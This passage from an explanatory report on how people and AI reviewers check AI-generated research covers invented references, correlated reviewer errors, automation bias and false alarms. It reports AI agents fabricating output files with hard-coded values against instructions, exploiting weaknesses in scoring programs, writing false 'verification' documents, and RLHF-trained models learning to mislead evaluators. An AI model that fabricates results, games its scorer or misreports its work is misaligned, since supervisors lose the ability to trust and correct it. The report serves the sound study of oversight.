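Reproducing a number was thus a different skill from finding out what was wrong with it, and AI-assisted teams did worse only at the second. They may have spent their time on problems the AI had suggested. The AI systems in the experiment were much weaker than current ones, so the gaps may have shrunk or reversed. The figures are also differences in the number of errors found, not the share of errors caught.

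### References that do not exist

A reader can also check a reference by looking up its title, which takes seconds, but many people evidently don't. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Those 51 papers, about 1% of the total, had all passed peer review.

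GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and the conference's organisers pointed out that an invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. But it shows that nobody opened the reference before publication, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper more closely.

The problem also occurs outside AI-generated work. At least 215 medical publications give a clinical trial registration number that does not exist, some probably because of typing errors. Evidently no editor or reviewer tried to look up these numbers.

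Checking a few references is a weak test. The affected NeurIPS papers had about two invented references each. If a report has 40 references and two are invented, looking up five at random finds at least one only 24% of the time. Checking the whole list with software is better, but the failures still need to be checked by hand because a real reference can fail an automatic search if its title contains a typo or changed before publication.

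As with code, a reference that passes the first check can still be wrong, because a paper that exists may not support the sentence that cites it. A reader short of time should open the references behind the report's main conclusions and find the cited passage or number.

### How accurate AI-written reports are

Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and reads scientific papers, links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), who built Kosmos, had scientists check 102 of these statements, and they judged 79.4% accurate. Accuracy depended heavily on what a statement was based on.

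| Basis of the statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |

Statements in the first two groups are fairly easy to check by rerunning the code or opening the paper. Statements in the third group combine several findings into a conclusion, and checking a single number or reference is not enough to tell whether it is right. These statements were the least accurate, though they are often what a reader most wants from the report.

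If a recommendation depends on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being accurate, all five are accurate only 32% of the time. The system dates from 2025, so current ones may do better. Software can also trace reported numbers to their source, but a correctly traced number may still be misinterpreted.

### Fabricated output

Some reports contain numbers that no calculation produced. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 30 published physics papers. The agents received each paper with instructions, wrote the code from scratch and had to deliver the numbers behind the paper's figures. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each result, so the researchers had reference answers to check the agents' numbers against.

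The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any of the papers. The best agent scored 92% for following instructions and delivering the required files and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. A casual reader might have been satisfied, because the first two qualities are much easier to judge from a report than the correctness of the code and data.

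In several tasks, agents fabricated output. Typically, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow calculations, and then filled the output files with fixed values or results from a simplified formula, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. In one task, the agent was supposed to simulate a system of many quantum particles by sweeping back and forth through it until the solution settled. The sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up, and the scripts that drew the figures plotted exponential curves with hard-coded decay rates instead of the simulation's results. Several of the figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

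Rerunning this code would have reproduced the figures exactly. A metamorphic test, such as changing the strength of a force, would have exposed the fabrication, because the figures would have stayed the same. The supervisor can also read the plotting script to check whether it uses the simulation's output.

Agents also made honest errors that were just as hard to see. For one paper on atomic nuclei, an agent replaced a full set of equations with a simpler model. The nuclei's overall binding energies and sizes were reasonably accurate, so comparing only those numbers with known results might have raised no suspicion. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million. A reader who compares a report with known results should therefore include at least one quantity that depends on the details of the method.

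Qiu and colleagues do not report how many tasks involved fabrication, and stronger models have appeared since they ran the test. But the agents were clearly told not to make up output and still did, so an instruction in the prompt is not enough to prevent fabrication.

### Reading the agent's notes

Agents often write more than the final report. They may keep a notebook of what they tried, or list known weaknesses in their last message. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system whose agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on mathematical, scientific and engineering problems for up to an hour at a time. A program scored each solution, and in four cases the agents exploited a weakness in the scoring. In two of those cases, the agents disclosed the exploit in their own writing before Ganesan had noticed it in the scores.

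One of these cases was a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add two 10-digit numbers. The score depended on how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, the network contained. An agent appeared to reach a single parameter by writing four others into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. A stricter count gave five. When asked for risks a reviewer should know about, the agent listed the loophole in its final message.

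The other disclosure came from a search for planets that pass in front of their stars and briefly dim them. An agent wrote in its notebook that it could earn extra credit for dips that occurred only once or twice, because the scorer set no limit on them. It then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs as possible planets.

The disclosures don't include the two remaining cases, but a simple check against a physical limit would have caught one of them. In an earlier round of the planet search, agents claimed dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light.

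Two out of four can't be treated as a catch rate, because the sample is tiny and includes only the cases that Ganesan eventually discovered. He did not systematically search the records for others. Reading the notes took little time, though, and also showed that at least ten runs had returned their starting solution essentially unchanged.

Notes can contain a clue that the agent fails to follow up. In one of Ganesan's runs without human supervision, an agent set up a search for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The best known network used 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the 180-comparison record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. None of the system's automatic checks caught the mistake.

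The agent that wrote the final report noticed that one document gave the record's score as 0.545 while the program gave 0.4545, but it did not find out why. Apart from rounding, the two scores add up to 1, as they would if somebody had reversed the scale. The mistake did no harm here because no agent found a better network. If one had, the system would have treated the better network as worse and left it out of the report.

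A supervisor can ask the agent directly which steps failed, what it replaced or left out, which numbers it did not calculate, and what a critical reviewer would object to. An admission is useful because it shows where to look. An answer that reports no problems is much weaker evidence, since Schwartz's Claude wrote "verification" documents for work that was wrong, and an agent cannot disclose an error it hasn't noticed.

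## Asking a second person or model

Another reader might notice an error that the agent missed. A supervisor can easily show the work to a colleague, a fresh session of the same AI model, or a model from another company. How much the second reader helps depends on whether it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### How catch rates combine

If two checks catch shares d₁ and d₂ of the errors and their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). The general formula, which also covers checks that tend to miss the same errors, is

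combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) − c

where c is the covariance of the misses: the share of errors that both checks miss, minus the share they would both miss if they were independent. For two checks that each catch 60%, c is 0 if their misses are independent, and the pair catches 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, c is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 and the pair still catches only 60%.

Two readers who never talk to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader catches 30%. Each reader then catches 60% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of all errors. If all errors were equally hard to find, both would miss only 16%, so c is 0.09. The pair catches 75%.

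A second reader with the opposite strengths would be more useful. If that reader catches 30% of the errors the first finds easy and 90% of those the first finds hard, each catches 60% overall, but only 7% of errors get past both. The covariance of their miss rates is −0.09, and the pair catches 93% of errors, compared with 84% for two independent readers.

In practice, a reader is usually more likely to miss an error that another reader has missed. Three independent readers who each catch 63% of the errors would together catch 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, but Panko's groups of three spreadsheet inspectors caught 83%.

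A second check can also increase false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of correct work and the supervisor acts on either flag, the false alarm rate is 9.75%.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A supervisor can ask someone to redo the work rather than read it, then compare the answers. Engineers have used this method for safety-critical software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the programs fail independently.

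Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

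Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were each right in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at a point is 180° if the point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggest that compilers and tests may remove many one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones. The same would apply to work that an AI agent has already tested.

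In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected.

Even when faulty programs came from different agent systems, they often failed exactly the same tests, as 87 of 158 such pairs did. Many programs were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

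Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs averaged 387 failures, and groups of three averaged 131. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, which cut the highest number of failures from 10,469 for a single program to 419 for a group. It couldn't remove an error that two of the three programs shared.

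AI models also tend to agree when they are wrong about other things. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The problem may not go away as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

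### The same model, a fresh copy or another company's model

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the model to check its own work in the same conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if the errors came from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors, but usually didn't without the added word.

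In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with three other models as reviewers. They reviewed 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Opus 4.6 had written, each with five seeded errors.

| Reviewer | Seeded errors found | Findings that matched a seeded error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same model, same conversation, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% |
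| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

A fresh session alone made little difference, and a weaker model from another company was no better than the original. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but on a score that combines both columns it was not significantly better than the fresh copy of Claude.

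The fresh copy and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In one pair of reviews, the fresh copy found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have found about 96. Neither found the other 65 (43.3%). Independent reviewers would have missed 35.9%, so c, the difference, was about 0.07.

Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found only 42.7% of the errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors where the mixed pair found 82, on the 29 pieces of work where the two could be compared. So the mixed pair may have beaten two copies of Claude largely because the added reviewer was better, and only partly because it was different.

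Each additional review by the same model tends to catch fewer new errors. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra look for errors in 110 faulty Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All had passed a set of visible tests, so the easier errors were already gone. One reading caught 10.7% and eight caught 30.0%, while eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of correct functions. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the catch rate to 48.2% and the false alarm rate to 36.0%.

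More readings may not catch many of the remaining errors. Of the faulty functions, 57 were not flagged by any of those three families. For 44 of these 57, two AI raters judged that the instructions did not determine the right output.

Dong's results also show that comparisons between companies can easily mislead. A stronger model from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku, caught only 3.6% of the faulty functions in eight readings and flagged only 3.3% of the correct ones. These figures count only problems that the reviewer rated serious enough to block the code. When Dong counted every comment, the Anthropic model caught 59.1% of the faulty functions and flagged 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught 34.5% and flagged 19.3%. The Anthropic model reported many problems but rarely rated them serious. The two models also ran with different settings, so the experiment can't show whether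 reviewers are biased towards their own company's work.

### An astrophysics benchmark with much higher catch rates

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) tested reviewers on software that analyses X-rays from black holes. Zhou planted 65 defects, one at a time, and ran a set of automatic checks on each changed version. The checks ran the software's own tests twice, looked for missing files and searched for phrases that often accompany invented values. They stopped 18 defects. Of the 47 that passed, 15 gave wrong results that the software's tests did not cover.

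Eight AI models from five companies then reviewed the 47 remaining defects, and each caught between 31 and 46 of them (66% to 98%). They also reviewed 69 sound changes and rejected between 0 and 40. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects, 46, but also rejected the most sound changes, 40, which is a false alarm rate of 58%. Most of the GPT models' objections to sound changes were about real weaknesses, though, usually in the tests.

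These catch rates are much higher than Song's, partly because of the scoring. Each of Zhou's changes contained one defect, and rejecting the change counted as catching it. Song scored five errors separately in each piece of work. A reviewer with an independent 40% chance of finding each of five errors will find at least one of them 92% of the time, which would be enough to reject the work. Song also used a program to match findings to errors by line number and keywords. The program may have missed some correct findings, because the work was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Rejections for the wrong reason explain little of Zhou's result, because 44 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 46 correct rejections named the planted defect.

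The defects also differed. Some of Zhou's changes contained invented values or tests that could not fail. Another 11 defects came from objections that the pipeline's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so an AI reviewer was known to be able to find such errors. Song's errors included missing functions. GPT-5.4 found only 21% of these, compared with 58% of factual errors.

Zhou's reviewers also had more information. They saw the instructions for the software, the results of the automatic checks and the rest of the code, while Song's mixed pair saw only the finished work. The models differed too, and GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4, so no single difference can account for the whole gap.

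### Showing the reviewer the original request

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much a review depends on the information the reviewer is given. The experiment used 47 software design documents with nine seeded errors each. For each document, an AI wrote a fictional conversation in which a developer agreed on the design. In one conversation, the developer asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. Fresh sessions of the same Claude Opus model reviewed each document with or without the conversation.

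| Type of error | Caught with document only | Caught with document and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed decision left out | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Error visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

Farrag chose the conflicts in the second row so that nobody could find them from the document alone, so the first row is more informative. There, the conversation helped the reviewer find many more omission errors. In Song's experiment, showing GPT-5.4 the original request made almost no difference, probably because fewer of the errors depended on it. A supervisor loses little by starting a fresh session with the original request and any later decisions.

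Running the document-only review three times only raised the catch rate for all seeded errors from 50.4% to 54.4%, but increased the number of findings to read from about 23 to 69.

A reviewer also needs to know which part of the work to judge. In another of Dong's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed code for single steps of larger scientific problems. When the request began with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct code, sometimes because the step did not solve the whole problem. When the request named the step as the task, it flagged only 36.0% of the correct code, but it also caught less of the incorrect code (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

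### Combining a model with a different kind of check

Two models that read the same text tend to miss the same errors, so a different kind of check may add more than a second model would. One such check traces each number in a report to its source. Zhou's system accepts a number only if it appears in the user's request or the recorded output of an approved program, or if the report gives its location in a published paper.

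Dong tested a similar check, which traced a report's numbers to its results file and log. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with these files, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report and both files. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, so the two checks together caught 72 of the 74 reports with errors.

Tracing a number confirms where it came from, but the program that produced it may still be wrong. Zhou's system also can't check whether the agent took the number from the right place in the output, and it doesn't compare numbers from published papers with the text of those papers. In one test, the system measured how strongly the X-rays from a black hole were polarised. All ten of its values for polarisation strength, or for how it changed with energy, were below the published ones, and tracing the numbers could not have explained why.

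Dong also combined an AI reviewer with a program that checked datasets against rules from their documentation. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty datasets, the AI flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Two independent checks with the same individual detection rates would together have flagged about 114, so the covariance was close to zero. The pair flagged only 2.9% of the clean datasets.

### AI reviewers of published papers

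*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared human and AI reviews of 82 Nature-family papers with no planted errors. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms and rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them select the best ones.

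However, the scientists judged 92.3% of the best human reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for the three AI models. The study can't provide catch rates because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained.

AI reviewers also repeated each other more than human reviewers did. When the researchers paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the specific criticisms that a human reviewer had made, so replacing the whole human panel with AI models would have lost more than half of what the humans found. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brought in new points, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and most of those were correct.

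Some of the false criticisms would have convinced anyone outside the field. One, from GPT-5.2, was that a particle physics paper lacked enough detail for others to reproduce its analysis. A physicist explained that the collaboration keeps this information internal and that nobody expects it in a paper. A careful reader could have caught Claude Opus 4.5's false criticism that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias in climate models, even without knowing the field, because the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

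### False alarms that the supervisor can't judge

A supervisor who can't judge an objection has to ignore it, find an expert or let the AI change the work. How often the objection is right depends on the error rate p as well as on the reviewer:

share of flagged work that is wrong = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If 5% of the work is wrong and the reviewer has GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in Zhou's benchmark (d = 98%, f = 58%), it flags 49 wrong and 551 correct pieces out of 1,000. About 8% of the flagged pieces are wrong. When there are no errors to find, every alarm is false. This happened in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), where automatic checkers raised 31 false alarms about code written by AI agents and no correct ones.

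Letting the AI act on every flag can make the work worse. Suppose it fixes 80% of the flagged pieces that are wrong but breaks 10% of the flagged pieces that are correct. It would fix 39 pieces and break 55, raising the number of wrong pieces from 50 to 66. Both rates are assumptions, but the example shows how a reviewer that catches nearly every error can still lead to more errors when most of the work is right.

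A reviewer's severity ratings help only a little in distinguishing correct findings from others. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of the findings that matched no seeded error. Some objections came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, such as a claim that a real software tool did not exist.

Jin and Chen (2026) studied false alarms in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by asking five models, none of them current, whether short programs met their requirements. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one set. Also asking for an explanation raised this to 58.5%, and asking for a corrected program as well raised it to 73.2%. The effect varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%. Both models also accepted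 fewer faulty programs when asked for more than a yes or no, but they had accepted only 2.4% to begin with.

Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were based on a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Such an objection can sound convincing to a supervisor who doesn't remember the exact request.

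Jin and Chen reduced these false alarms by running the model's corrected program alongside the original. If the original passed the tests and the correction either behaved the same way or failed, they overruled the model's objection. On the same set of programs, this lowered the average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models also accepted slightly more faulty programs.

A supervisor can check a reviewer's objection without reading the code by asking for a specific input that makes the program fail, the output it should give, and the sentence in the request that requires that output. The supervisor can then run the program on that input to see whether it behaves as the reviewer claims, and look up the sentence. This doesn't work for some objections, such as that a statistical method doesn't suit the data. The program may run exactly as intended even if the objection is right,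 so the supervisor still needs someone who knows the method.

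## How closely people check AI work, and why its errors can be hard to see

The catch rates so far apply only to work that somebody checks. If a supervisor checks 40% of the work with a method that catches 60% of errors, the overall catch rate is 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%. Suppose 20% of the work is wrong and the check flags 5% of correct results. About 16% of the work the supervisor uses will then be wrong, compared with 9.5% if the supervisor checks everything.

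### What people do

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter (*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*). Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. In one, the AI had to count the items bought in November that were later returned, but it added up the units instead of counting the different products. In another, it listed the top-rated Nivea products but overlooked the brand "Nivea Men".

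Participants could read the code and the AI's explanation, and they could open the data table after each step. In 41 of 52 sessions they began by following the AI's procedure, and many turned to the data only after something had looked wrong. A weakness of this order is that a person's idea of the correct result can come from the work they are checking. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, found that the result matched, and accepted a wrong answer.

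Gu and colleagues don't report a catch rate, but they list the steps of every session. Participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 sessions with a wrong analysis (72%) and in 6 of the 13 with a correct one (46%). These were suspicions, not final verdicts. Some came from general knowledge; for example, one participant pointed out that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film.

These analysts had just done a practice task with an error in it, and researchers were watching them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers ordinary use. The company used an AI model to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of these conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a program or a document.

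Users gave clearer instructions in those conversations but questioned the result less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

Perhaps people treat work that looks finished as finished. But Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may check the work outside the conversation, by testing a program or showing a draft to a colleague. The figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

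A newer survey, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), covers the checks that such records miss. An AI interviewer spoke to 129 people who had signed up for a course on using AI. About half (51%) described comparing Claude's work with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person's opinion. Among the 62 who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was a lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time.

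Participants were slightly less confident in judging whether work was complete (3.5 out of 5) than whether it was correct (3.7), which fits the low catch rates for omissions in other studies. Eighteen accounts described an error that the user had missed, but people can report only the errors they later discovered. Most participants used AI every day and had volunteered for the interview, so typical users probably check less.

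Supervisors may also be checking the work less often, so each check would have to cover more of it. Bhave and colleagues cite a finding that the time AI agents work before a person intervenes nearly doubled within months.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. The students who accepted a rigged calculator's answers showed it, and trained professionals can show it too.

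*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

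Assignment was random, so the bad advice probably caused the difference. The course did not fully protect the doctors, even though they were free to ignore the AI. But the scores don't show what share of the inserted errors the doctors caught.

In Khojah's eye-tracking study, software practitioners spent longer on code labeled as AI-generated, so people don't always look at AI work less carefully. But extra time helps only if the reader uses it to question the result.

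### When errors are rare

People also become worse at finding errors when there are few to find. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

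If people checking AI work miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a more reliable AI won't reduce the errors that reach the user as much as it reduces the errors made. Suppose an AI gets 500 of 1,000 results wrong and the supervisor misses 7% of the errors, so 35 reach the user. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong but the supervisor misses 30% of them, 3 reach the user. The better AI makes 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer reach the user.

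Looking for a tool in a picture is much simpler than looking for a mistake in a program, so the exact figures may not apply to checking programs. But in many of the inspection experiments, every spreadsheet or program contained several errors, so their catch rates may be higher than a supervisor would achieve with an AI that is usually right.

### Business professionals who knew the AI made mistakes

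Even people who expect errors can miss serious ones. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and regularly used marketing data, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

Participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written the code and revised it until it ran without crashing. The model then described its methods and results in plain English, and the researchers corrected any descriptions that did not match the code. Participants saw only these descriptions.

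The researchers tried hard to make participants sceptical. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

The participants still missed many flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. No flaw was found by everyone, and some of the serious ones went unnoticed. For example, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another task, the AI looked for the highest possible sales but never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody noticed, although doing so required no technical knowledge.

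The participants, who were marketing and sales professionals, noticed missing steps less often than wrong ones. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. When the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, nobody named the ones it had left out.

Some participants approved of the general approach without examining the details. One was impressed that the AI had compared two forecasting methods. The AI had reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which means its forecasts were typically off by roughly 11,600 (the square root). Whether this is good depends on normal weekly sales, which the description did not give.

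Participants could sometimes criticise technical work, and about 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content. (The paper gives the total as 79 flaws, but the GRIM test shows that two of its three percentages are impossible for that number. All three would fit a total of 54.) Other criticisms were mistaken. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the forecasting model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

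Virk and Liu then tested whether a clearer presentation would help. They recruited 18 new participants and divided each description into numbered steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each step. The table shows how many people noticed that the AI had tested only one price.

| Presentation | Participants who found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
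| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

If numbered steps made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first two rows would still occur by chance about 14% of the time. This was also the only flaw for which formatting helped substantially. The alternatives helped on four of the eight tasks, perhaps by encouraging people to think, but on others they seemed to distract people from simpler problems.

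The samples were small, the model is old, and participants might do better with their own company's data. Some of the "flaws" were possible improvements rather than clear errors. The study is therefore better evidence that warnings and rewards are not enough than it is of how many errors current users miss.

### Why AI errors may be harder to see

Errors in AI work will arguably be harder to see than errors in human work, even if a person checks both equally carefully. The AI's work has already passed through two processes that remove only the errors that look wrong.

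An agent's own debugging can remove visible signs of error. Llama revised its code until it stopped crashing, so participants never saw a crashed analysis. Training can also make errors harder to see. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct, both earn the same reward. On a hard task, the wrong answer is usually easier to produce, so training may favour it.

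Debugging fixes visible errors, but training can also teach a model to hide them. Suppose a first draft contains 80 visible errors and 20 hidden ones, and a supervisor catches 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Fixing the errors the supervisor catches would leave 8 visible errors and 18 hidden ones.

| What happens before the check | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
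|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| The agent fixes 90% of the visible errors | 8 | 20 | 33% | 19 |
| Training turns half of the visible errors into hidden ones | 40 | 60 | 42% | 58 |

The catch rate falls in both cases, but debugging reduces the number of errors that get through, while the training in the last row more than doubles it. A low catch rate on AI work therefore does not by itself show that the work is worse.

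People also fix what looks wrong and want others to approve of their work. The argument is that the effect is stronger in models, because a model may go through far more rounds of rating and revision than any employee.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the training part of the argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic score that predicts their ratings.

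The researchers trained two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and the students could run the programs on their own inputs. The catch rates below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

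| Task | Training reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitated judgments of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions | Imitated the preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training made evaluators approve more of the work, but hardly more of it was correct. The evaluators did not become careless. The students spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after training, compared with 540 seconds on those written before.

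Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers.

A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, raises serious doubts about part of this result. It examined the experiment's code and found that the stories were cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The automatic score used as the reward was also calculated without access to the story. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly and could learn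 almost nothing except how to persuade.

The critics repeated one of the two story experiments with complete stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not measure the catch rate.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. The critics did not rerun this experiment. Its result seems more trustworthy than those for the stories, since most descriptions were complete and a correct program would also have earned the reward. But ten students judged programs from one small model, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in current systems.

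The critics accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' feedback, but they dispute the size of the effect. The disagreement suggests that such training is most harmful when a model can't do the task and the rater can't tell.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how RLHF changed a model's answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top rating for user satisfaction, a 48% increase. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead increased less. The experiment did not measure whether users caught fewer errors.

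### Models that overstate their work

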